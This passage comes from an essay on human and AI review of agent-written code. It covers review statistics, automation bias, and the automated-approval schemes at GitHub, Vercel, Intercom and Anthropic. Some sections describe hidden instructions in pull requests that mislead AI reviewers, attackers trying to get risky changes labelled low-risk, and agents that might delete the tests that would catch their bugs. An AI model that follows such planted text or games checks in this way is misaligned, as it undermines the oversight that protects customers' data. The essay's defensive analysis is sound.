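People who don't understand the affected code can still take part in the review. Bacchelli and Bird point out that if the only expert wrote the change, nobody else can review it well. Tomas should be free to comment on the cache, and he will learn about group policies by doing so, but his approval shouldn't be the one that lets the change merge.

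For changes on reserved paths, the engineer who submits an agent's work could add a statement that she can explain and maintain it. She could easily write this without meaning it, so the owner should ask at least one question that the agent's summary doesn't answer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes missing reasons, checks and ownership as "reviewability debt", which the reviewer has to resolve if the submitter doesn't. Asking for the statement moves some of that work back to the engineer who started the agent.

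The insurer also shouldn't rely on one person's memory to prevent another leak. It should add a test in which two employees on the same group policy open the page within a minute of each other, and a comment beside the cache explaining why the key includes the customer. The next agent to edit the function will read the comment, and the test will fail if the agent removes the customer from the key. Someone who understands the system has to write the test, but the approver of the next change won't have to remember the problem.

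Sometimes nobody understands a piece of code, perhaps because its last owner has left and agents have maintained it since. The insurer should then treat the path as having no qualified owner, even if the file lists one, and accept only changes that it can easily reverse. Meanwhile, an engineer needs time to learn the code, and rewriting a small part by hand is a good way to test her understanding. About a fifth of the survey's respondents already do something similar when they review difficult AI-written logic. The work might take her a week, which is a lot for code that appears to work. But this path handles medical claims, and if no one understands it, the insurer will have to learn about its next group-policy problem from a customer's complaint.

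## Do people still examine what they approve when agents write most changes?

The available records often don't show that people examine the changes they approve. In popular public projects, most pull requests from agents have no recorded human review. At one company that opened its records to researchers, human reviews became rarer and less detailed as agents took over writing the code. However, these records miss some of the reading that people do, and the number of changes seems to affect review more than whether an agent wrote them.

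Marta, who is responsible for the claims database, knows about group policies, so she would probably spot the fault that let the cache show one employee's claims to another if she read the code. She could still miss it in three ways. The change could merge without anybody reviewing it. She could scroll to the bottom at the end of a long day and approve it. Or she could rely on the summary, in which the agent accurately reports that the portal now stays under its limit of 50 requests a second and that every test passes, but doesn't warn her about group policies because it didn't know about them.

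A branch rule can block a merge until Marta approves it, but she can still approve it carelessly or after reading only the summary.

### What public projects record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It then compared 9,616 of the agent-written pull requests with 5,574 written by people in the same repositories.

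| | Agents' changes, all repositories | Agents' changes, shared repositories | People's changes, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Reviews by AI systems only | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| A person took part | 5,350 (15.9%) | 2,896 (30.1%) | 1,718 (30.8%) |

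The first two groups together make up 84.1% of the agents' pull requests, though Duma and colleagues print 84.0%. They also write that people and AI systems both took part in 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but their count, 4,034 out of 12,975, gives 31.09%. The printed percentage looks like the count with a decimal point inserted, and the error doesn't affect the main finding.

Someone may have read a change even if no review was recorded. A maintainer can read it, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count even a formal approval as "no review" if it came without a comment. A developer who runs Claude Code on her own computer may have read the change before she opened the pull request. Some of the 33,596 pull requests were never merged, so nobody had to approve them.

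The count can also overstate human review, because it includes comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). A comment from a person's account may also be an agent's work, as at Bashi AI, where review agents drafted one engineer's comments.

Comparing agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories is more informative than the 84%. In those repositories, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a colleague had written them. In the remaining repositories, about 90% of agents' changes had no recorded human review, but the study has no human-written changes there to compare them with, so those projects may review everyone's work lightly.

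People's behavior in their reviews differed more. In the shared repositories, about 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. A reviewer may give an agent instructions after reading a change carefully or instead of doing so.

Other counts show how much the result depends on definitions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) covers the same number of pull requests and finds feedback on 7,408 of them (22%) after filtering the comments to isolate human responses. Feedback also varies widely between agents. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), GitHub Copilot's pull requests drew an average of 1.31 human comments, compared with 0.05 for those from OpenAI's Codex. Codex's changes, unlike Copilot's, appear under a developer's own account, so other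 people may assume the developer has already checked them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably cause it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already received less review than others in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

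### Longer conversations about agents' code

When people do discuss an agent's code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 public projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code had 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code.

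This is compatible with the findings of Duma and colleagues, because a pull request that nobody comments on has no conversation to count. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved a person reviewing an agent's code. A longer conversation also isn't always a closer examination. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent offered to put some changes in a separate pull request and then said it couldn't create one. Much of the reviewer's effort went into finding out what the agent could do.

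Reviewers also asked less about the reasons for a change. Questions aimed at understanding made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code. An AI model sorted these comments, and its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample. Asking why a colleague wrote something can reveal overlooked group policies, so reviewers who ask less may miss them.

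In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if all its tests passed. For refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's change and 19.7% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%, so most would want an explanation whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

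These answers describe intentions, and a reviewer who holds this standard may still relax it when 12 pull requests are waiting. Rahman and colleagues also treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the order and wording of the questions could have inflated them.

### More changes for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal for each engineer to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

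The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company used AI reviewers to make up most of the shortfall in human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
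|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments per reviewer roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed amount of attention than a loss of interest. Reviewers kept examining about as many changes closely as before, and they approved the extra ones without comment or left them to an AI reviewer.

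As in the public repositories, agents' authorship alone doesn't explain the decline. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

The weaker review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These crude measures miss outages, security flaws and code that nobody can maintain, and He and colleagues claim only that there is no sign of a sudden decline. A leak like the insurer's could go unnoticed for months and wouldn't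 appear in either measure.

Even if the risk per change stays constant, total risk rises with the number of changes. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's peak weekday merges rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Honeycomb now aims to make each failure easy to contain rather than to hold the number of incidents steady.

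Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, report similar pressure at Salesforce, where code volume rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer engaging with those changes, which is plausible because larger changes should take longer to read. But they give no figures for review time, and their article presents the tool Salesforce built in response, so their evidence is weaker than He and colleagues'.

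Reviewers outside these companies also report more work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Two thirds want the automated tests to pass before they start reviewing, and 64.9% postpone or skip AI-written changes with vague, generic descriptions. This saves them time, but it also means a bad change can get their attention because its description is well written.

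### Approval as a habit

People approved changes without comment long before agents wrote them. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. In a selection they checked by hand, superficial review was 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with comments.

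Even with that ratio, most silent approvals could still be careful. If 4% of commented reviews were superficial, for example, 14% of silent ones would be. A one-word spelling correction needs no discussion. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the related issues, but developers pushed more new commits after a silent approval. Unless the platform cancels old approvals, they then also apply to code that the approver never saw.

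The habits reviewers formed on people's code may work less well on agents' code. In the essay *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss argues that experienced reviewers look for traces of a colleague's thinking. A vague variable name suggests that the colleague was unsure what the variable held, and a forgotten case shows where their attention lapsed. Agents' code shows no sign of uncertainty, even where it calls a function that doesn't exist. Voss doesn't test this observation, but it would explain why skimming now misses some mistakes that it used to catch.

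People are even more likely to approve permission prompts by habit, because the prompts interrupt work they want finished. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent accept the great majority of them. Most of the requests may be harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. It would be more useful to know how often people refuse a harmful request that appears among a hundred harmless ones.

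### Relying on a summary

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 2025 experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, 29 experienced developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. Those who started from the AI review focused on the places it pointed to and searched the rest of the code less. They found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

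For Marta, the danger is greatest where the AI review reports nothing. If it flags a badly named variable in the cache, she will probably look at that variable, but if it doesn't mention group policies, she has less reason to think about them than if she had read the code first.

A second AI opinion helps only if it can differ from the first. Of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 928 began with an agent reviewing an agent's code, and in 872 of those (94%) the agent was reviewing its own. An agent that reviews its own code may catch a slip, but it is much less likely to catch a false assumption, because it will probably make the same assumption again.

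Salesforce's tool groups related changes and adds summaries to the pull request, partly so that reviewers don't have to work out a change's purpose from 20 separate files. It also shows the reasoning behind its warnings, so a reviewer can dismiss a bad one. But when the tool misses an issue, the reviewer has no warning or reasoning to check. Marta could reduce this risk by reading the code before the summary, at least for changes that the insurer reserves for people.

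Some teams want to move people's attention from the code to the intention behind it. Hyrax's *When the PR Is the Wrong Artifact to Review* (2026) describes Anthropic's playbook this way, because the pull request is no longer the main thing people review. Anthropic has good reason to look for such methods. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) reports that Claude Tag, which lets staff give Claude work in Slack, now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests, though this figure doesn't show who approved them.

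Reading the plan would have helped with the cache. "Save each answer under the policy number for one minute" is a single line, and Marta would probably have objected to it before the agent wrote any code. Reading the plan wouldn't have helped with the pull request titled "Fix typo on refund page", because the intention was harmless and the danger came from an access policy that the agent also widened. A person who approves only the intention therefore needs a separate check that the code does nothing else, such as the code-owners rule that stopped that change.

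### Blame without control

If the insurer requires Marta's approval for everything, it may end up with someone to blame but no better protection. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

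One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, which they had rarely practised because of automation. Much of the public account focused on their mistakes. An engineer who approves agents' code all year and has to explain it during an outage could be in a similar position.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, raised a broader objection in a 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The insurer could make this mistake by giving an agent write access to the live database because "a person approves every command". Without that rule, somebody might ask whether the agent needs the access.

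Elish's argument is a reason to give approvers control, not to stop asking people to approve things. If the insurer removed Marta from the process, an agent's mistake would still harm customers, and it would be harder to hold anyone accountable. Green's objection is harder to answer, because a company can sincerely believe that its approvals work. He proposes that before institutions rely on human oversight, they show evidence that people can carry it out. Software teams can do this more easily than many of the agencies he studied, because an engineer can often test whether a change is faulty, while an official who overrides a prediction about a person may never learn whether the prediction was right.

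### What a real decision requires

An approver makes a real decision only if she has enough time, the right information, the power to refuse and few enough requests. Marta needs to see the code itself and know what depends on it. Her refusal has to stop the change, even when her manager wants it released that afternoon. If she hasn't refused or questioned anything in six months, the insurer should find out whether the agents are excellent or she doesn't feel able to say no.

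The following figures are illustrative. Suppose agents at the insurer produce 100 changes a day, and a person needs 15 minutes to examine each one:

100 × 15 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours a day.

If the insurer reserves a tenth of them for people:

10 × 15 = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours a day.

Whether 25 hours of review is feasible depends on how many people share the work. In April 2026, the active developers whom He and colleagues studied each opened about 44 pull requests. At that rate, 47 developers would open 100 in a working day. Split evenly among them, the reviews would take each person 32 minutes a day, or less than three hours a week. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) cites a 2013 survey in which participants in open-source projects spent 6.4 hours a week on reviews. A company that claims it has no time to read its agents' code may have chosen to spend that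 time on other work.

The even split fails when an approver has to understand the affected code. If only five people know the claims system well enough and all 100 changes affect it, each of them faces five hours of review a day. If only a tenth of the changes are reserved for people, each reviewer needs half an hour a day. The reserved changes will usually be harder, so 45 minutes per change may be more realistic. Each reviewer would then need an hour and a half a day, which is a lot but manageable without skimming.

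The insurer can also use this calculation to limit how many hard changes its approvers take on each day. If its five approvers can each spare an hour and a half a day, they can examine ten hard changes properly. An eleventh should wait until the next day, because a rushed approval in the last three minutes would look the same in the records as a careful one. If the queue keeps growing, the insurer can train more approvers, make some of the reserved actions reversible, or have its agents produce fewer changes. It also has to decide how to check the other 90 changes, and an AI reviewer's approval may be enough for some of them.

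Approvers may have enough time to examine a change and still not do so. The insurer could test for this by occasionally sending an approver a change with a known fault. It would first tell the team about the practice and set up a script to stop the change from merging. One missed fault would mean little, since careful reviewers miss things too. If the approvers missed eight out of ten, the insurer would know that its rule was recording who approved each change but providing very little protection.

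## Which approvals can be given to an AI reviewer?

An organisation can let an AI reviewer approve a change if a mistake in it would do little harm and engineers could quickly undo it. At the insurer, most of the 90 changes a day that it doesn't reserve for a person might qualify. People have to decide in advance which changes qualify, and that decision shouldn't depend entirely on an AI system's judgement. An automated approval of a spelling correction then carries out a decision engineers have already made, much like a rollback they approved beforehand. If the AI reviewer also decides which changes are harmless, it makes part of that decision itself.

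### Copilot's approvals on GitHub

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot submit approvals that count towards a merge. A year earlier, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* had argued that developers would always make the final decision. The option is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. The feature is in public preview, so its rules may change.

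It isn't clear whether Copilot can satisfy a rule that requires a code owner's approval. According to GitHub's overview of Copilot code review, its approval satisfies "your repository's required-approval rule the same way a teammate's approval would". Neither the overview nor GitHub's instructions for using the reviewer mention code owners. GitHub's page on code owners describes them as people or teams with write access and doesn't mention Copilot. This suggests that Copilot's approval doesn't count as an owner's, but a company should test this. An administrator could have Copilot approve a harmless change to an owned file and check whether the merge stays blocked.

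Even if Copilot can't replace the owner, it may replace the second human reviewer. Suppose the insurer requires two approvals for a change to `/policies/`, including one from the security team. If Ines gives the owner's approval and Copilot gives the other, only one person reads a policy change that two people used to read. The insurer can prevent this by leaving `/policies/` off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

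It should leave out `package.json` too. GitHub lists dependency files among those that Copilot doesn't review. Since `package.json` can contain commands that run during installation, Copilot's approval would not be evidence that those commands had been checked.

Copilot also has two levels of review, Lite and Balanced, and GitHub recommends Balanced for security-sensitive code. The level chosen when someone requests a review overrides every other setting, and the requester's own default overrides the repository's. An engineer could therefore get a Lite review of the login code even if the repository's administrators had chosen Balanced. Someone has to check Copilot's overview comment to see which level it used.

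GitHub still advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot doesn't replace human review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer that doesn't approve pull requests, because approval is "still a human call". Some companies, including Anthropic, have since given AI reviewers a larger role in approval in their own repositories.

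### How three companies divide the work

Vercel, Intercom and Anthropic have each described a scheme for automated approval. All the results are self-reported, and all three companies sell AI products.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers one repository containing the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one. Now a language model reads each change, with its title and description, and labels it high-risk or low-risk, and Vercel's software approves the low-risk ones. Whatever the label, fixed rules require a person to approve any change that affects 100 or more files or a path with a code owner.

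Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and people first reviewed large, high-risk pull requests after 9 hours instead of 24.7.

Vercel says that an agent reviews these changes, but the scheme it describes approves them based on their risk label and doesn't require a search for faults. A low-risk change with a bug will merge unless a test catches the bug. The low-risk class also includes changes to tests, so the model might let an agent delete the test that would have caught the bug.

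Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an AI reviewer that looks for faults. Intercom, which makes customer service software, divides the review among several agents. One checks that the pull request explains the problem, another checks that the code matches the description, and others check logic and safety. In a trial on old pull requests, the reviewer objected to a one-line text change. The engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

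More than 19% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases now merge without a human reviewer. Intercom's AI reviewer does not approve large or complex changes, which encourages engineers to split them up. Small changes are easier to check and reverse, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, as the insurer's one-line refund limit shows.

At Anthropic, people sort code into risk tiers, and Clinton reports that entire codebases still require human approval. The company logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Another round of testing covers rules that must always hold, and can trigger extra manual reviews. One such rule, which the insurer's cache broke, is that no user can read another's data.

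The Claude Code team applies the same idea within one product. In Willison's interview, team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that code owners personally review every change to the product's critical core, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. AI review is increasingly enough for what Wu called the outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this point, giving up human review only for files where the AI reviewer seemed to catch every issue.

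| Company | How it sorts changes | What stays with people | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | A model labels the risk, with fixed rules for owned paths and very large changes | High-risk changes and owned paths | 58% of pull requests in one repository merge without a human reviewer |
| Intercom | The AI reviewer refuses large or complex changes | Changes it refuses, and any that an engineer wants a person to review | Over 19% approved automatically |
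| Anthropic, according to Clinton | People tier the code by risk | Entire codebases, and critical code in others | Substantive review comments on 54% of pull requests, up from 16% |

Anthropic's result shows that its AI reviewers find more to comment on, but it doesn't show how often they approve something they shouldn't. According to the company's product announcement, engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure measures only false alarms and doesn't count faults the reviewers missed.

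### Why low revert rates prove little

Companies often defend automated approval by citing how few approved changes engineers later had to revert, or undo. That measure can make an AI reviewer look good simply because the reviewer gets the easier changes.

Suppose engineers revert 0.4% of easy changes and 5% of hard ones, whoever approves them. The AI reviewer gets only easy changes, while people get equal numbers of both. The revert rate will be 0.4% for the AI reviewer and 2.7% for people, nearly seven times as high, even though the choice of approver made no difference.

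Intercom reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the code, so they aren't direct evidence about who should approve it. The comparison may also be unfair, because agents now drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and the few that engineers still write by hand are probably unusual. Intercom also had no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests, but even with a true revert rate of 2%, a run of 100 would have none about 13% of the time.

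Vercel made a better comparison, between low-risk changes that skipped review and low-risk changes that a person reviewed anyway. Engineers reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 that were reviewed. Vercel's conclusion that skipping review made no measurable difference is fair, but two reverts are too few to rule out a difference. If the two reverts were distributed at random among all 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones that worried them.

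In the same data, the revert rate for the whole repository was 1.7% before the experiment. For low-risk changes that people reviewed, it was 0.39%. Most of the gap between the AI's revert rate of zero and the earlier 1.7% therefore comes from selecting low-risk changes, not from automated approval.

A company could compare human and AI reviewers by randomly assigning low-risk changes to one or the other. Reverts of such changes are rare, so it would need about 5,800 changes in each group, or about a year's worth at Vercel's volume, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. The comparison would also miss any faults that nobody noticed.

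### The case for going further

These schemes all require a person to review the riskiest changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review should stop being mandatory for nearly all other changes. The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and presents no new data.

He argues that agents can do everything review is for more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can search the full code and its history, propose a fix and test it, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and their colleagues may wait days for the result.

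Monperrus then argues against the compromise most companies have chosen, in which agents write the code and people must approve it. Agents produce plausible code whose errors are hard to spot by reading, so people approve it because it looks right and passes the tests. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read less carefully. The company loses much of the speed it wanted and gains little protection. He adds that as AI reviewers find more of the faults, fewer remain for a person to catch, while that person's time costs as much as ever.

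The studies of silent approvals and crowded review queues support the second part of this argument but don't establish the first. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software. A reviewer has a different task, which is to find problems in someone else's change that nobody has reported. He also describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), but Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average, and Vercel calls its own model's classification probabilistic.

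Monperrus's proposal is more cautious than its title, since he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. That leaves a dispute about how much code counts as low-risk and who decides.

The Claude Code team judges the risk of a change by what it affects and how the AI reviewer has performed on that part of the code. This implies that whether a person has read the change is a poor measure of its risk. According to Willison's interview, after an incident engineers find the pull request that caused it and improve the AI reviewer so that it catches the fault. They also add the pull request to a set of tests for later versions of the AI reviewer. This is an advantage over human review, because a person who misses a bug may remember it next time, but their colleagues won't know about it unless that person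 tells them.

The team can't fully verify that an AI reviewer meets the standard of catching every issue, because it can count only the issues that somebody found. Suppose the reviewer has caught all 60 known faults in a folder. By a common statistical rule of thumb, its true miss rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. The rate could be even higher for a kind of fault that isn't among the 60.

### Shared mistakes, hostile text and accountability

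An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% of faults get past both, compared with 20% if they always miss the same ones.

Monperrus proposes using several reviewers, possibly built on different models, and specialised models for security. But GitHub selects the models behind Copilot's reviews and doesn't let customers switch them, so the insurer can't ensure that its reviewer and coding agent use different ones. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

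Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewers don't share blind spots because each has a narrow task and its own context. Separate tasks probably help, since a reviewer that looks only for data leaks is more likely to check who can see a cached answer. But they don't give the reviewers information that all of them lack, such as the fact that the insurer's policy numbers are shared.

Instructions hidden in a pull request can also mislead an AI reviewer, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem. This makes the files that instruct Copilot bad candidates for automated approval, because Copilot follows the version in the pull request it is reviewing.

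Vercel limits the damage by giving its model no tools and only two possible answers. Its software strips out invisible characters that could hide instructions, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and returns a change to human review if the model fails. Engineers also run three simulated attacks every time they deploy the system, and the model has to resist all of them.

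Vercel says a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk pull request approved automatically. This understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk. The fixed rule for owned paths prevents the worst cases, since no text in the pull request can change it.

The third objection is that nobody is accountable for an automated approval. Monperrus accepts that legal and company rules assume a named decision-maker, but he thinks escalating uncertain or risky changes to people is enough. Escalation doesn't help when the AI reviewer is confident and wrong. Intercom holds the engineer who ships the change accountable and expects them to watch it go live. This works if the engineer knows what the change does. If an agent wrote it from a one-sentence request and another agent approved it, the engineer may know little about the change beyond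 that request.

The insurer could instead name an owner for each rule that permits automated approval. If the head of the payments team signs the rule for `/src/pages/`, she is responsible for choosing that folder, for the tests the rule relies on and for noticing when the rule stops working, but she doesn't have to claim that she read every spelling correction.

### What sorting mistakes could cost

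The most serious failure in these schemes is a risky change that gets a low-risk label and then passes the AI's review. A company can estimate how often this happens by multiplying three numbers:

automated approvals a week × share wrongly sorted as low-risk × share of faults the AI misses

Vercel's figures give the first number. If 58% of 400 pull requests merge without a person, that makes 232 automated approvals a week.

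To calculate the second number, we have to assume how many pull requests affect security. Vercel reports that its model flags 92% of security changes as high-risk, so it labels the other 8% as low-risk. If 40 of the 400 weekly pull requests affect security, the model mislabels 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 of them, or about 1.4% of the 232. This estimate ignores Vercel's fixed rules, which would catch some of them.

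Suppose also that an AI reviewer misses 30% of the faults in such changes. The result is

232 × 0.014 × 0.3 ≈ 1.

About once a week, then, a risky change would merge in which the AI reviewer would have missed a serious fault if it had one. Most changes have no serious fault, but if 5% of these risky ones do, about 2.5 serious faults a year would reach the shared code this way. Without any search for faults, the figure would be about eight, minus any that the tests catch.

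Sending the 3.2 changes to a person might not be better. If people miss 60% of the same faults, about five a year get through, twice as many as with the AI reviewer. If a person and an AI reviewer both check the changes and their mistakes are independent, about 1.5 a year get through. It is therefore better to have both review risky changes.

The percentages for security changes, serious faults and missed faults are invented, and a company should replace them with its own. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats sorting and review as independent chances to catch a problem. A model that mistakes a dangerous change for a harmless one has probably overlooked whatever makes it dangerous, so it could miss well over 30% of the faults in those changes.

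### Fixed paths or a model

A company can sort changes by file path, have a model judge their content, or do both. A path rule gives the same result every time, and persuasive text can't change it. But it misses risks in unexpected places, such as a refund limit written into an ordinary program file. A model may catch that limit because it reads the change itself, but it can also misread the change or follow a hidden instruction.

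In the same illustration, suppose path rules cover 90% of the 40 security changes:

| How the company sorts changes | Risky changes approved automatically each week | Serious faults that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 4 | 3.1 |
| Model only | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Both, where either can require a person | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the two methods fail independently. But a model is also likely to miss security code in an odd place, so the real benefit would be smaller. Still, the combination stops everything that either method would have stopped alone.

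This works only if the model can raise a change's risk tier but never lower it. A spelling correction in the login folder would still need a person's approval. Vercel's rule for owned paths has this effect.

Vercel designed its model to err towards the high-risk label, but the model labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the code. For the cache, it might find only a short function that saves answers for a minute. A safer rule would automatically approve only changes on a list of known harmless types, such as text corrections, and send the rest to a person. More changes would wait for a person, at least until engineers had added the common harmless types to the list.

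### Keeping the delegation reversible

A company can decide provisionally how far to trust an AI reviewer, as long as it can withdraw the reviewer's authority before much harm is done. Problems are easiest to find before the reviewer has any authority.

The insurer could test Copilot's judgment before giving it authority to approve changes. Every Copilot review on GitHub includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even when Copilot's approvals are switched off. The insurer could spend three months comparing these assessments with its engineers' decisions, looking closely at every change that Copilot would have approved and a person refused. Vercel first ran its model silently and adjusted the instructions for about three weeks until the model met the company's accuracy targets. Vercel then showed engineers the model's labels and asked them to report mistakes before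 it let the labels take effect.

Clinton describes a similar trial for every new AI reviewer at Anthropic. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. This is much faster than waiting for reverts, because the team knows which changes are bad and can try 50 in an afternoon. The insurer should include some of its own past faults in the test, such as the cache fault.

**Sampling.** Once the AI reviewer's approvals count, people need to keep checking some of them. If the insurer had Vercel's 232 automated approvals a week, checking a tenth of them for 15 minutes each would take just under six hours a week. With 3.2 wrongly sorted changes a week, a random sample of that size would include one about every three weeks. Weighting the sample towards riskier changes, as Anthropic does, should find them sooner. Checking after the merge may still be too late to protect customers. At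 Intercom, merged code goes live in 12 minutes on average.

Intercom lets any engineer request human review of any change. Vercel describes a narrower right, under which engineers can request review of the pull requests they submit. The broader right is better because the person who wants to merge a change quickly has the least reason to request a review. Engineers do use the option at Vercel, where 43% of low-risk pull requests still got a voluntary review, although 70% of those reviews contained no comments.

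**Rollback and a stopping rule.** Engineers should be able to reverse every automatically approved change, which is another reason to exclude changes that delete or expose data. They should also decide beforehand what would end automatic approval. Vercel would have stopped if the revert rate had passed 5.1%, three times the old rate for the whole repository. That limit is loose for low-risk changes, because engineers had been reverting only 0.39% of them. Vercel also set a 1% limit for the changes that skipped review, which would have revealed a problem much earlier.

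The AI reviewer can change after the trial. The Claude Code team runs its full set of tests before adopting a new model, but Copilot's customers don't control when GitHub changes the models behind its reviews. The insurer could repeat its test with planted faults every month and turn off Copilot's approvals if the results got worse.

Turning off the AI reviewer's approvals takes a minute, but people then have to resume reviewing. If nobody on the payments team has read `/src/pages/` for a year, the team's reviews may be worse than the AI reviewer's for the first few weeks. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving the sampled changes to the folder's listed owners, so that they keep reading some of its code while the AI reviewer approves the rest.
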